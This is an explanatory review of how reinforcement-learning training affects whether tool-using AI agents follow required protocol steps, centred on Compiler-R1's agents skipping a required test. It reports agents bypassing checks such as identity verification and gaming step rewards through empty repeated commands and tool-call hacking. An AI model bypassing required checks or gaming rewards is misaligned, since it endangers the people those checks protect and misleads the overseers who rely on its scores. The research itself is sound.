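# Protocol compliance and optimisation quality in tool-using AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

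## Background: tool-using agents, protocols and rewards

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling outside programs such as search engines, databases or compilers and using what they return to decide what to do next. Developers now often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many agents must also follow a set procedure. For example, a bank's agent must verify a caller's identity before it opens an account record, whatever the caller wants.

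An agent may skip a required step and still reach a good result, and a score based only on the result will not reflect the omission. *Compiler-R1* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to shrink compiled programs and found that a mid-sized model got better results than a smaller one but followed its procedure far less often.

### Agents, tool calls and traces

A language model on its own only produces text, and its knowledge ends with its training data. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how tools let it act: search gives it current information, running code gives it exact arithmetic, and connections to other systems let it change things in the world. A tool call is a structured request to run a tool. In *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), it is a short record with the tool's name and a value for each parameter.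 Surrounding software extracts the request from the model's output, runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model continues.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer requests, such as changing a pending order, in a simulated online shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written policy and fifteen tools, seven of which can alter the database, and a second language model plays the customer. The retail policy in the follow-up benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start by looking up the user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. Before any change to the database, the agent must also list the details and get an explicit yes. To change a pending order, the agent should therefore follow roughly these steps: ask for the email address, call the lookup tool, read the order,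 describe the change, wait for the customer's agreement, call the tool that modifies the order, and report back.

The full record of a run is its trace. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, define it as an ordered list of tool calls, each of the form

$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),$$

where $n_i$ is the tool's name, $a_i$ the arguments, $r_i$ the result and $i$ the position in the run. For the shop this is not quite enough, because the customer's "yes" is a message and not a tool call. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, therefore keep the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and every message from user, agent and tool in sequence. The choice matters more than it may seem, since nobody can check a rule about confirmation against a log that leaves out the conversation.

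### Protocols and required checks

An interaction protocol specifies the steps an agent must take and their order. For example, it may require the agent to authenticate before changing an order. Elkoussy and Perez write their protocols in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else. One of their examples requires that a citation eventually follow every search. A given trace either satisfies such a rule or violates it, regardless of whether the final answer is right.

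A required check is a protocol step that verifies something before the agent may continue. A bypass is a run in which the agent continues without that check. The term describes the trace and does not imply intent, because the model may have misread the policy, lost track of it in a long conversation, or learned a shorter sequence of steps in training.

How much a bypass matters depends on what the check is for. Some checks improve the result. In an airline case that Sharma and colleagues examine, a customer with seven reservations asks the agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two and earns a perfect score, but it never looks the reservations up again to confirm that the cancellations went through. Nothing went wrong that time. Tool calls can fail silently, though, and an agent that never looks again will sooner or later report a cancellation that did not happen, at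 which point the result suffers too. (The example is weaker than it looks as a case of disobedience, since the requirement to look again came from a plan that the researchers' software derived from the task. It was not among the broken policy rules they list.)

Other checks avoid unnecessary work. The Compiler-R1 agent must test its own first proposal and should call a search tool only if that proposal fails to beat the compiler's standard setting. An agent that goes straight to the search may well produce an equally good program, but it may have run a search it didn't need.

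The identity check in the shop does neither of these things. It protects the account holder, but the score does not show this. The policy in *τ²-Bench* requires the lookup even when the customer has already supplied the user ID. The lookup then adds nothing the agent needs for the task, and if the caller really is the account holder, the database ends up the same with or without it. The rule exists for calls in which the caller is somebody else. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls such rules outcome-neutral, meaning that keeping or breaking them does not determine whether the agent solves the task. Its examples include respecting business hours and not repeatedly calling a person who does not respond. The label is a little loose, since Li and Shi also observe that breaking these rules often raises the apparent success rate, but a score based only on the result still cannot reward an agent for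 following them.

An agent can bypass a protocol only where the protocol relies on the agent to follow it. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests voice agents on a utility's billing line, where no account tool works until a verification tool has matched the caller's details. The agent therefore cannot reach an account without the check, though it can still invent facts about one. Yao and colleagues enforce some rules in software and leave others to the agent. Their software rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent is responsible for applying the airline's baggage allowance correctly. The banking instructions in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) require the agent to match two of four personal details and then call a separate tool to log the verification, which at least leaves a record for an auditor to look for.

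### The two stages of training

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example traces. SFT raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the example, given everything before it. For the chemistry agent in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), each example repeats a sequence of reasoning, tool call and returned result until it reaches a final answer. If all the examples contain a required check in the same place, the model learns the check as part of the pattern.

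In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the agent produces its own runs, the tools actually execute, and a reward guides the agent instead of examples. According to Hu and colleagues, the field has shifted towards this method because fixed examples teach little about exploring or recovering from errors. But an agent that is free to depart from its examples may drop a check as well as find a better search query.

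Researchers call SFT before reinforcement learning a cold start, and the evidence on what it contributes is mixed. *One Policy Is Enough* reports that models learn the tool-calling format slowly from reinforcement learning without SFT first, and that the cold start is worth at least as much as reinforcement learning on its own. In *VepAgent* (2026), which concerns predicting events in video, models in preliminary runs without SFT called tools less and less often as training went on. The paper's explanation, a mismatch between the tools' visual output and the model's earlier training data, is a guess. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found that a cold start did not improve final accuracy but did prevent training from occasionally collapsing into garbled calls that no tool could execute. It seems that SFT mostly teaches the model to make valid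 calls in the expected sequence, and that its effect on the final score varies with the task.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. τ-bench scores agents this way, giving 1 if the final database matches the single correct state and the agent's replies contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get a full score despite a violation, such as issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. They accept this because the score is fast to compute and doesn't require subjective human judgement.

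A process reward depends on the steps the agent takes. It might add a bonus when the agent completes a required check, or subtract a penalty when the agent changes an order without completing the check.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of the two approaches on grade-school mathematics. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and, separately, how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone got 23.5% of answers wrong, against 22.3% for a model trained to imitate worked solutions. Among solutions with right answers, however, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the second's. These last two figures are rough because they rest on human ratings of 200 problems per model,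 and the 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7% depending on whether both raters or only one had to flag the error. Errors in arithmetic also differ from protocol violations such as skipping an identity check. Still, the comparison shows that two methods can have similar rates of wrong answers but quite different rates of wrong steps.

Many training set-ups combine outcome and process rewards, and what the process reward can teach depends on the details. Qian and colleagues add a point when the required fields of the agent's output appear in the right order, and score the tool calls separately against reference calls. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes an agent trained with an outcome reward and a process score. The process score applied only to failed runs, on the grounds that successful runs already satisfy every item on the scoring list. This is reasonable when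 a run cannot succeed without satisfying every item, but it would teach the agent nothing about an identity check that successful runs can omit.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way to train agents on such rewards. Its predecessor, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), needs a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate how well a run ought to go. GRPO drops that model and compares runs with each other. The agent attempts the same task several times, each attempt receives a reward, and the average of the group serves as the yardstick. For run $i$ in a group of $G$ runs, the advantage is

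$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

that is, the run's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of runs with a positive advantage more likely and those of runs with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far a single update can move the model. Some recent work, including *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leaves out the division and keeps only the difference from the mean.

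If an agent attempts the order change four times under an outcome reward, each run scores 1 for the correct final database and 0 for anything else. Two runs verify the customer and change the right order. The third skips the verification and changes the right order, and the fourth verifies the customer but changes the wrong order. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The three successful runs, including the one that skipped verification, therefore each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the failed run gets about −1.73. As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, an outcome reward gives every step of a run the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces everything in the third run, including changing the order without verification, and discourages everything in the fourth, including the identity check.

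If all four runs had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group, no matter how many runs had skipped the check. The outcome reward therefore at best gives no incentive to follow an outcome-neutral rule, and under some conditions the same calculation can favour bypassing it.

### Four kinds of run

If result and protocol are separate questions, a run can come out in four ways. In the shop they look like this:

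| | Protocol followed | Protocol broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Good result** | The agent verifies the customer and changes the right order | The agent changes the right order without verifying the customer |
| **Bad result** | The agent verifies the customer, then changes the wrong order or leaves the task unfinished | The agent skips the verification and changes the wrong order |

The mixed cases are not rare. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored completion and compliance separately over 20,160 runs, and counted a run as a success only if it passed on both. Missing workflow steps counted against completion, so the compliance score mainly concerns forbidden actions. When they made the goal of a task vague or left it out, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points while most runs stayed compliant; some of those agents had properly stopped to ask what the user wanted. When they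 blurred or removed the constraints instead, completion fell by only 2.1 points and compliance by 73.0. The second result is little evidence of disobedience, because the agents were often breaking rules that nobody had told them. It does show that finishing the work is very weak evidence of having kept to the rules.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct end state but violates mandatory constraints. A benchmark that checks only the end state gives such a run the same score as a compliant one. Evaluation of agents trained by reinforcement learning still largely centres on whether the run succeeded, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026).

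When an agent gets a good result but breaks the protocol, it might have sensibly skipped a step that was no longer useful, or it might have failed in a way the score could not measure. A developer often cannot tell which from the trace alone.

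## A compiler-tuning agent that skipped its required check

Compiler-R1 makes it easy to distinguish the result from the procedure, because the result is a simple count and the required procedure has only a few steps. Pan and colleagues, who presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, also measured the two separately at three model sizes.

### Compiler passes and instruction counts

A compiler turns source code into something a machine can run. LLVM, the compiler toolkit used in Compiler-R1, first translates a program into an intermediate representation (IR), a simple instruction language between source code and machine code. It then rewrites the IR in a series of passes, each making one kind of change. For example, one pass deletes code whose result is never used, and another removes computations the program has already done. The passes can change the program's size and speed but should not change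 its behaviour. Compiler-R1 concerns size, measured as the number of IR instructions left after the passes.

The order of passes matters because one pass can create opportunities for another to improve the code. The agent could choose from 124 passes in any order, which allows more than 10²⁰ different sequences of ten. Compiler developers therefore supply presets, and `-Oz` is LLVM's preset for making programs as small as possible. A preset does not adapt its choice of passes to each program, so a tailored sequence can beat it, though usually not by much. *Learning Compiler Pass Orders using Coreset and Normalized Value Prediction* (2023) describes a learned method that beat `-Oz` by an average of 4.5% across 4,683 code repositories not used in its training.

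Pan and colleagues score their agent in the same way, by how many fewer instructions a program has than it would have after `-Oz`:

$$\text{OverOz} = \frac{N_{Oz} - N_{agent}}{N_{Oz}}.$$

If `-Oz` leaves a program with 700 instructions and the agent's sequence leaves it with 665, the improvement is 5%.

### The protocol

The agent does not see the program's code. It receives 56 statistics about the code, such as the number of branches and the number of instructions that load from memory, along with the starting instruction count. The prompt then sets out the procedure:

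1. Propose a pass sequence and test it with `instrcount`, a tool that applies the sequence and returns the improvement over `-Oz`.
2. If the improvement is positive, give that sequence as the answer.
3. If it is zero or negative, call `find_best_pass_sequence`, a tool that searches for a better sequence.
4. If the search finds a sequence that beats `-Oz`, give that as the answer. Otherwise answer `-Oz`.

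The required check is the test in step 1. Pan and colleagues print three traces that comply with the protocol, one for each way a run can end. In the first, the agent's own proposal beats `-Oz` by 6.9%, and the agent submits it. In the second, the proposal does 4.3% worse than `-Oz`, so the agent calls the search tool, receives a different sequence that does 1.9% better, and submits that. In the third, the proposal does 2.6% worse, the search finds no improvement, and the agent submits `-Oz`.

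The paper doesn't include a trace of an agent skipping the check, but it says that such an agent calls the search tool directly, without testing a proposal of its own. On the second program, the run would go roughly as follows: the agent reads the statistics, calls `find_best_pass_sequence`, receives the sequence that does 1.9% better, and submits it. Assuming the search returns the same sequence each time, the agent submits the same answer as in the compliant trace, using one tool call instead of two.

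The two runs would differ on the first program. The bypassing agent would run a search that the protocol makes unnecessary, and the result might be better or worse than the 6.9% it could have got from its own proposal. A search could well do better in some cases, because under the protocol the agent must submit the first proposal that beats `-Oz`, even if that proposal wins by only 0.1% and a search would have found 3%.

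Skipping the test and submitting an untested proposal would be much riskier. The same researchers trained other models to predict a pass sequence directly, without tools. With one attempt per program, the 7B version (7 billion parameters) did 14.78% worse than `-Oz` on average. It did 4.66% better only when the researchers took the best of 40 attempts. The test therefore reduces the risk of submitting a bad sequence, but an agent that goes straight to the search tool avoids most of that risk too, because the tool reports how its sequence compares with `-Oz`.

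### Training and reward

The researchers started from three of Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5-Instruct language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each one with SFT on 800 example traces, then with reinforcement learning on about 19,000 episodes over 40 update steps. They used GRPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm for all three models, and also tried PPO and REINFORCE++ on the 1.5B model.

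To make the SFT examples, the researchers first looked for pairs of passes in which the second pass shrinks a program on its own and shrinks it further if the first runs before it. They joined these pairs into a graph, took random walks through it to generate 100 candidate sequences for each program, and kept the candidate that did best against `-Oz`. They then wrote a simulated trace in which an agent proposes a sequence, tests it and responds to the result. All three printed examples begin with the test, so a model that learned to imitate them would test first.

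The reward in the second stage has two parts:

$$R = w_f R_{format} + w_a\,\alpha\,\text{OverOrig}.$$

$R_{format}$ is 1.5 if the trace follows one of the permitted paths and 0 if it does not. The permitted paths include a correct first guess and a fallback to the search tool. OverOrig is the reduction in instructions compared with the original program, before any optimisation:

$$\text{OverOrig} = \frac{N_{orig} - N_{agent}}{N_{orig}}.$$

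If the program in the earlier example started with 1,000 instructions, the agent's 665 would give an OverOrig of 33.5%, compared with 30% for answering `-Oz`. Pan and colleagues chose this measure for training because it gives steadier feedback than OverOz. An agent that fails to beat `-Oz` still gets some credit for shrinking the program.

The paper calls the reward outcome-based, but its first term is a process reward because it depends on the steps in the trace. An agent that skipped the test should have lost that term. This assumes that the software checking the path required an `instrcount` call before a search, which the description implies but does not state. The paper gives no values for $w_f$, $w_a$ or $\alpha$, so readers cannot calculate how much extra shrinkage would have made up for a lost format reward.

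### Results by model size

The researchers tested the agents on 335 programs from seven benchmark suites. They report the improvement over `-Oz` and, separately, a success rate, the share of programs on which the agent carried out the protocol correctly. They measured the success rate at two repetition penalty settings.

| Model | Improvement over `-Oz` | Protocol success, penalty 1.05 | Protocol success, penalty 1.10 |
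|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.87% | 83.36% | 79.69% |
| 3B | 5.12% | 45.56% | 42.61% |
| 7B | 8.46% | 51.92% | 96.71% |

The 3B model's improvement over `-Oz` was 1.25 percentage points higher than the 1.5B model's, but its protocol success was 37 or 38 points lower, depending on the penalty. With 335 test programs, chance differences in which programs were included should move each success rate by only about five points either way, so they don't explain the gap in compliance.

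The gap in outcome is less well supported. The table's averages weight the seven suites equally, and most of the 3B model's lead comes from one suite, NPB, a collection of numerical programs. On NPB, the 3B model improved on `-Oz` by 15.42%, against 8.42% for the 1.5B model. On the other six suites, the 3B model averaged 3.41% and the 1.5B model 3.12%, and the 1.5B model was ahead on three of them. It would be safer to say that the 3B model did about as well as the 1.5B model on most programs and much better on NPB.

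One possible reason is that the 3B model used the search tool more. Conventional search programs also did very well on NPB. OpenTuner, for example, improved on `-Oz` by 26.19% there but by only 6.09% on average. This is weak evidence, because nearly every method in the comparison did best on NPB. A score for `find_best_pass_sequence` run on all 335 programs without a language model would be much more informative. If the tool alone scored around 5%, the model would have contributed little to the 3B result. Pan and colleagues do not report such a score, nor how often each model called the tool. They do report average times per program of 20, 22 and 26 seconds for the three sizes, so any extra searching by the 3B model cannot have taken much time.

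### The repetition penalty

A language model generates text by giving every possible next token a score and choosing among the high-scoring ones. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, to stop the model from repeating itself endlessly. A penalty of 1 changes nothing. At 1.10, the usual software adjusts the score of each token that has already appeared, dividing it by 1.10 if it is positive and multiplying it by 1.10 if it is negative.

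The Compiler-R1 agent, however, has to repeat some text. It must copy the program's file path exactly into each tool call. It also writes its pass sequence in its reasoning, again in the call to `instrcount`, and a third time in the answer if the test succeeds. A high repetition penalty could corrupt this copying, while a low one could let the model get stuck in a loop. Either failure would count as a breach of the protocol, though neither has much to do with whether the model has learned to test before it searches.

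For the 7B model, raising the penalty from 1.05 to 1.10 nearly doubled the success rate, from 51.92% to 96.71%, apparently with no change to the trained model. The same increase lowered the two smaller models' rates by three or four points. In their discussion, Pan and colleagues quote the better figure for each size, so they compare the 7B model at 1.10 with the others at 1.05. At 1.05, the 7B model is only about six points above the 3B model and far below the smallest one. The 3B model comes last at both settings, but the order of the other two depends on the penalty.

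The paper does not report which penalty was used when measuring the improvement over `-Oz`. This hardly matters for the smaller models, but it matters a great deal for the 7B model, because the 8.46% could belong to an agent that followed the protocol almost every time or to one that failed it on about half the programs. In the second case, the 7B model, the best optimiser of the three, would be a clear example of good results with poor compliance.

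The preprint also gives a single figure for each configuration, with no error bars or repeated training runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed, and one run per size doesn't show how much they would vary here. The choice of algorithm alone made a considerable difference. At a penalty of 1.05, the 1.5B model reached 83.36% with GRPO, 71.04% with REINFORCE++ and 65.97% with PPO.

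### Does model size explain the difference?

Pan and colleagues suggest that the 1.5B model followed the protocol more faithfully because its smaller capacity kept it closer to the patterns it learned in SFT. They write that the 3B model sometimes skipped the test and went straight to the search tool. They attribute the 7B model's balance of compliance and performance to its greater capacity and better-tuned settings.

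The researchers also tested models after SFT, before any reinforcement learning, and the 1.5B model did not follow the protocol even fairly well. It should have done so if the first part of this explanation were right.

| Model | Protocol success after SFT only (penalty 1.05 / 1.10) | Change after reinforcement learning, in points (1.05 / 1.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26.98% / 41.08% | +56 / +39 |
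| 3B | 4.93% / 2.72% | +41 / +40 |
| 7B | 36.85% / 9.50% | +15 / +87 |

The 1.5B model followed the protocol in fewer than half of its runs after SFT. Reinforcement learning then roughly tripled that rate at a penalty of 1.05 and nearly doubled it at 1.10, so the model cannot have complied only because it kept to its earlier behaviour.

The idea that the model knew the procedure and then found a shortcut in training fits the 3B model even less well. After SFT, it carried out the protocol in fewer than 5% of runs, so it had very little compliance to lose. Reinforcement learning raised that rate by about 40 percentage points, as much as it did for the 1.5B model at the higher penalty. The 3B model's lower final rate is mainly due to its lower starting point.

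A weaker version of the researchers' explanation may still be right, in which SFT supplied enough correct runs for reinforcement learning to build on. SFT clearly contributed something, because a 1.5B model that had reinforcement learning without it reached only 22.55% at a penalty of 1.05 and 8.92% at 1.10. Under GRPO, the model can learn from the format reward only if at least one attempt in a group follows the protocol. Suppose each group had eight attempts (the paper doesn't give the number). A model that complies 27% of the time would produce at least one compliant run in about 92% of groups, while a model that complies 5% of the time would do so in about a third. The 3B model would therefore have had far fewer chances to learn the procedure early on, and training lasted only 40 steps.

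That would explain the 3B model's final score by its starting point, but not why the starting point was so low. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because the 7B model did better than both of the others after SFT at the lower penalty. The cause could be something particular to the 3B model or to the settings of that one SFT run. The 3B version was also the weakest of the models that predicted pass sequences directly, without any protocol to follow. With 40 attempts, it improved on `-Oz` by 1.96%, compared with 3.15% for the 1.5B version and 4.66% for the 7B version. This suggests that the 3B model is harder to fine-tune for compiler work in general. One way to test the starting-point explanation directly would be to continue SFT on the 3B model until it followed the protocol as often as the 1.5B model before starting reinforcement learning.

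Another problem is that the explanation attributes both the drop in compliance from 1.5B to 3B and the rise from 3B to 7B to greater capacity. Both could be true if a model needs some capacity to find a shortcut and more to do well without one. But with only three models and one training run for each, some explanation of this kind would have fitted almost any pattern.

### What the success rate counts

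So far, "compliance" has covered more than the required check. Pan and colleagues define success as carrying out the interaction protocol, including correct tool calls and output formatting. An agent that tested its proposal properly but left out a bracket in its answer could fail on this measure, just like one that never ran the test.

The 3B model failed on about 54% of programs at a penalty of 1.05. The researchers say only that it bypassed the test "occasionally", and they give no count. If that word is accurate, most of the failures were something else, such as malformed calls or missing answers. The true bypass rate could lie anywhere from a few percent to just over half. (The success rates may themselves be averages over the suites. Neither 83.36% nor 45.56% corresponds to a whole number of programs out of 335.)

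Judging roughly from the outcome scores, a fair number of the 3B model's failed runs probably still returned good sequences. When a run produced no usable answer, the researchers substituted `-Oz`, which scores zero. If every failed run of the 3B model had ended that way, its compliant runs would have needed to beat `-Oz` by about 11% on average to produce the overall figure of 5.12%. The same calculation for the 1.5B model gives less than 5%, and it seems unlikely that the 3B model was more than twice as good whenever it complied. The failed runs that returned good sequences may have bypassed the check, or they may have had minor formatting faults that did not spoil the answer.

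This reasoning assumes that the outcome average includes runs that failed to follow the protocol. The paper is slightly unclear on this, since it says the evaluation covers all "successful interactions". If that meant only runs that followed the protocol, we could learn nothing about bypasses from the 5.12%. The phrase more naturally means runs that returned a usable answer, because the researchers say that runs with protocol violations can still contribute high scores.

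A short program could count the bypasses by checking whether each stored trace calls `find_best_pass_sequence` before any call to `instrcount`, and could record malformed calls separately. The results would show whether the 3B model often skipped the test or mostly failed to write valid tool calls, and whether the bypassing runs produced smaller programs than the compliant ones.

### Later systems from the same group

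Several of the same researchers later built a second agent, *AwareCompiler* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which has a knowledge base of compiler advice in place of the search tool. Under its prompt, the agent must ask the knowledge base for a sequence, verify it with `instrcount`, adjust its strategy if the result is negative, and then answer. The test is still required, but the paper does not report how often the agent performed it. Unlike Compiler-R1's "success rate", AwareCompiler's is the share of generated passes that are valid, and a sequence can be valid even if the agent never tested it.

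The paper's example shows why the missing figure would be useful. In that run, the agent tests a first attempt and finds no improvement. It then consults the knowledge base, adds the recommended pass, and submits the new sequence. The printed trace doesn't include the required test of this new sequence. The sequence was 3.2% better, and the paper presents the run as a success. The agent may have tested its final answer, since the trace also omits the call to the knowledge base and so may be abridged.

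AwareCompiler's reward has three parts: one point for the correct format, a check that the answer is valid, and a score for the reduction in code size. Lin and colleagues removed each part in turn. With the full reward, the agent reduced code size by 30.03%. Without the performance score the reduction fell to 12.50%, and without the format reward it fell to 8.02%. Removing the format reward did more harm than removing the performance score, probably because an answer in the wrong format cannot be used, however good the sequence inside it. Some parts of a protocol are therefore necessary for any result, while others, such as testing a proposal before a search, are not, and a single success rate that combines them hides this difference.

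These percentages are not comparable with Compiler-R1's, because they measure the reduction from the original program. On the same scale, `-Oz` achieves 29.98%. The 1.5B version of AwareCompiler only just exceeded that, and the 3B and 7B versions fell short, at 27.86% and 29.47%. An agent that tested every final answer and fell back on `-Oz` whenever the test was negative could never do worse than `-Oz`. AwareCompiler's prompt does not require that fallback, so these agents may have tested their sequences and submitted them despite a poor result, or they may have skipped the test. We cannot tell which from the published figures.

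Later work gives little support to a general explanation based on model size. In AwareCompiler, the smallest model got the best results and the 3B model the worst. In *ECCO*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same three sizes of Qwen2.5 to reduce running time. With a single attempt, the 3B model did best, beating LLVM's `-O3` preset by 7.03%, compared with 5.04% for the 7B model and 4.38% for the 1.5B model. With 32 attempts, the three were almost level. These are outcome scores on different tasks, so they do not directly contradict the pattern of compliance in Compiler-R1, but they show that the order of the three sizes can change between systems. ECCO also removed the decision that Compiler-R1 left to its agent. The model proposes a starting sequence and a separate search program then improves it, so the model cannot call the search too early.

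## The case for judging an agent by its result

Several companies that build agents advise developers to judge agents mainly by what they achieve. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. The company's engineers found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. They write that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct route.

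Both pieces are about evaluation, but Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) take the same view of training in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. They reward only correct final answers, arguing that extra rewards for tool calls distort the goal and can push a model towards calling tools almost always or almost never.

None of these authors holds that steps never matter. Google wants to know whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely, and Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires an identity check. The best case for going further than they do would be that many steps are only means to a good result, that training on results can find better methods than people would have written down, that agents can game rewards for steps, and that written procedures go out of date.

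### Steps as means to a result

Many protocol steps exist only because they usually help. The required test in Compiler-R1, for example, spares the agent a search when its own proposal is already good enough. Whether this saves anything depends on the costs. Suppose a test takes time $t$, a search takes time $s$, and the agent's first proposal beats the compiler's preset with probability $p$. An agent that follows the protocol always runs the test but searches only when the proposal fails, so its expected time is

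$$t + (1-p)s.$$

An agent that goes straight to the search takes time $s$. The test therefore saves time only if $p > t/s$. If a search takes ten times as long as a test, the test pays for itself once more than 10% of proposals succeed. If a search is as quick as a test, the test can never save time, and an agent that drops it loses nothing by doing so. (The published results give neither $p$ nor the two costs, so we cannot tell which case applied to the compiler agents.)

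OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* applies similar reasoning to software tests. It suggests a prompt that tells the model not to write tests for reversible, low-impact code changes, and to repeat tests only when new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it. But the prompt also tells the model to complete required checks.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one kind of check helps agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking on screenshots or calling text tools. After a tool call, the agent normally receives a new screenshot showing the outcome. This is often redundant, because the tool has already returned its result as text. Removing these screenshots, and keeping two past screenshots instead of four, cut the agent's input by about a third but lowered its accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Retraining the agent under the same restrictions eliminated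 the loss. It then solved 37.8% of tasks with about half the input of the version that kept its screenshots, which solved 33.0%.

The same work also shows where the argument is weak. A find-and-replace tool can report success after replacing nothing, and the screenshot is then the only sign of the failure. As with the airline agent that never confirmed its cancellations, checking matters only in the few runs where a tool fails silently, and a developer who measures the average benefit over a few hundred tasks could easily miss those runs. The argument also doesn't cover rules that have no effect on the outcome, such as the shop's identity check.

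### Finding better strategies than the examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides the best-known evidence that outcome rewards can take a model beyond its examples. Its researchers argued that human examples cap a model's performance, so they skipped SFT and trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO alone. They rewarded the model for correct final answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and for putting its reasoning between set markers.

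During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its own work and explore alternative approaches, although the reward did not depend on any of this. This suggests that an outcome reward can teach an agent to make a check that improves its answers, even if no one specifies the check as a step.

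However, the model's reasoning mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read. The answer score did not measure readability. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added readable example traces and a reward for the share of words in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance. Readability was much like an outcome-neutral rule here, and the researchers had to reward it separately.

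R1-Zero worked only in text, and it is less clear that outcome rewards lead to new strategies for using tools. *ToolVision* (2026), which studies models that use image tools, reports that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens behaviour that SFT has already introduced, and that outcome-only rewards discourage models from exploring tools. The example traces used in SFT may therefore limit the strategies a model can find later.

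Cui and colleagues dealt with this problem through their choice of training questions. They let a model start on a question about an image, then had it continue four times with a tool's output and four times without. If the output raised the success rate by at least half, they classed the question as one where the tool could repair a failure. Such questions made up half of the reinforcement learning data, and the training rewarded only correct answers. Compared with ordinary GRPO on the same data, the method raised accuracy from 89.3% to 93.2% on questions about documents and from 81.4% to 88.3% on a text-recognition benchmark.

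This supports the claim that an outcome reward can teach a model when to use a tool. But the researchers first had to measure where the tools helped, so they still used information about the steps to select the data, though not in the reward. Tool calls were also optional, so we can learn little from the experiment about steps that an agent must take every time.

### Gaming the rewards for steps

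Scoring software gives a process reward for any output it accepts as the step, so an agent may learn to produce output that passes without doing the useful work. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found this in *Lean4AgenticRL* when they trained agents to fix software bugs and carry out tasks in a command-line terminal.

The agent first planned its work. Language models then divided each run into stages, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a fix. Each run earned +1 or −1 for its final result, and each stage earned +1 or −1, with a smaller weight, for meeting or missing its goal. Code could check some of the goals, but a language model had to judge others. One goal called for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, and an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

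The researchers therefore added a penalty for empty actions, such as the third identical command in a row, commands that only print fixed text, and rerunning a command when nothing had changed. To test the penalty, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the agent solved 56.0% with the penalty and 49.4% without it. The agent trained without the penalty made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with it, and repeated commands 66.8% more often than the model had before this training. The empty actions filled the agent's context and contributed little to the solutions.

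This is good evidence that agents can game step rewards, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards work better. In the same set-up, an agent trained by ordinary GRPO on results alone improved for about 15 training steps, then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. The agent with stage rewards and the penalty improved steadily. Even the agent that gamed its stage rewards finished above the original model's 44.0%. Wang and colleagues appear to have made only one run of each kind, and their method also changed how GRPO compares steps, so the stage rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

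They also limited the stage rewards, which counted for at most half as much as the final result and applied only in groups where every run failed or at least 75% succeeded. The results alone give a less reliable training signal in such groups.

An agent can also take a rewarded step without gaming the reward and still get no better results. When Fan and colleagues added a bonus for tool calls, tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%, but accuracy on new tasks did not improve. They concluded that the bonus had taught the model to choose tools but not to use them competently.

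In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem, which they call tool-call hacking, in research agents, which answer questions by searching several sources. An agent earns a high reward by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools and with rewards for correct format and correct answers. Afterwards, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads the pages a search finds. In a separate test, they replaced the contents of tool responses with the word "content", and DeepResearcher often carried on as though it had found what it was searching for.

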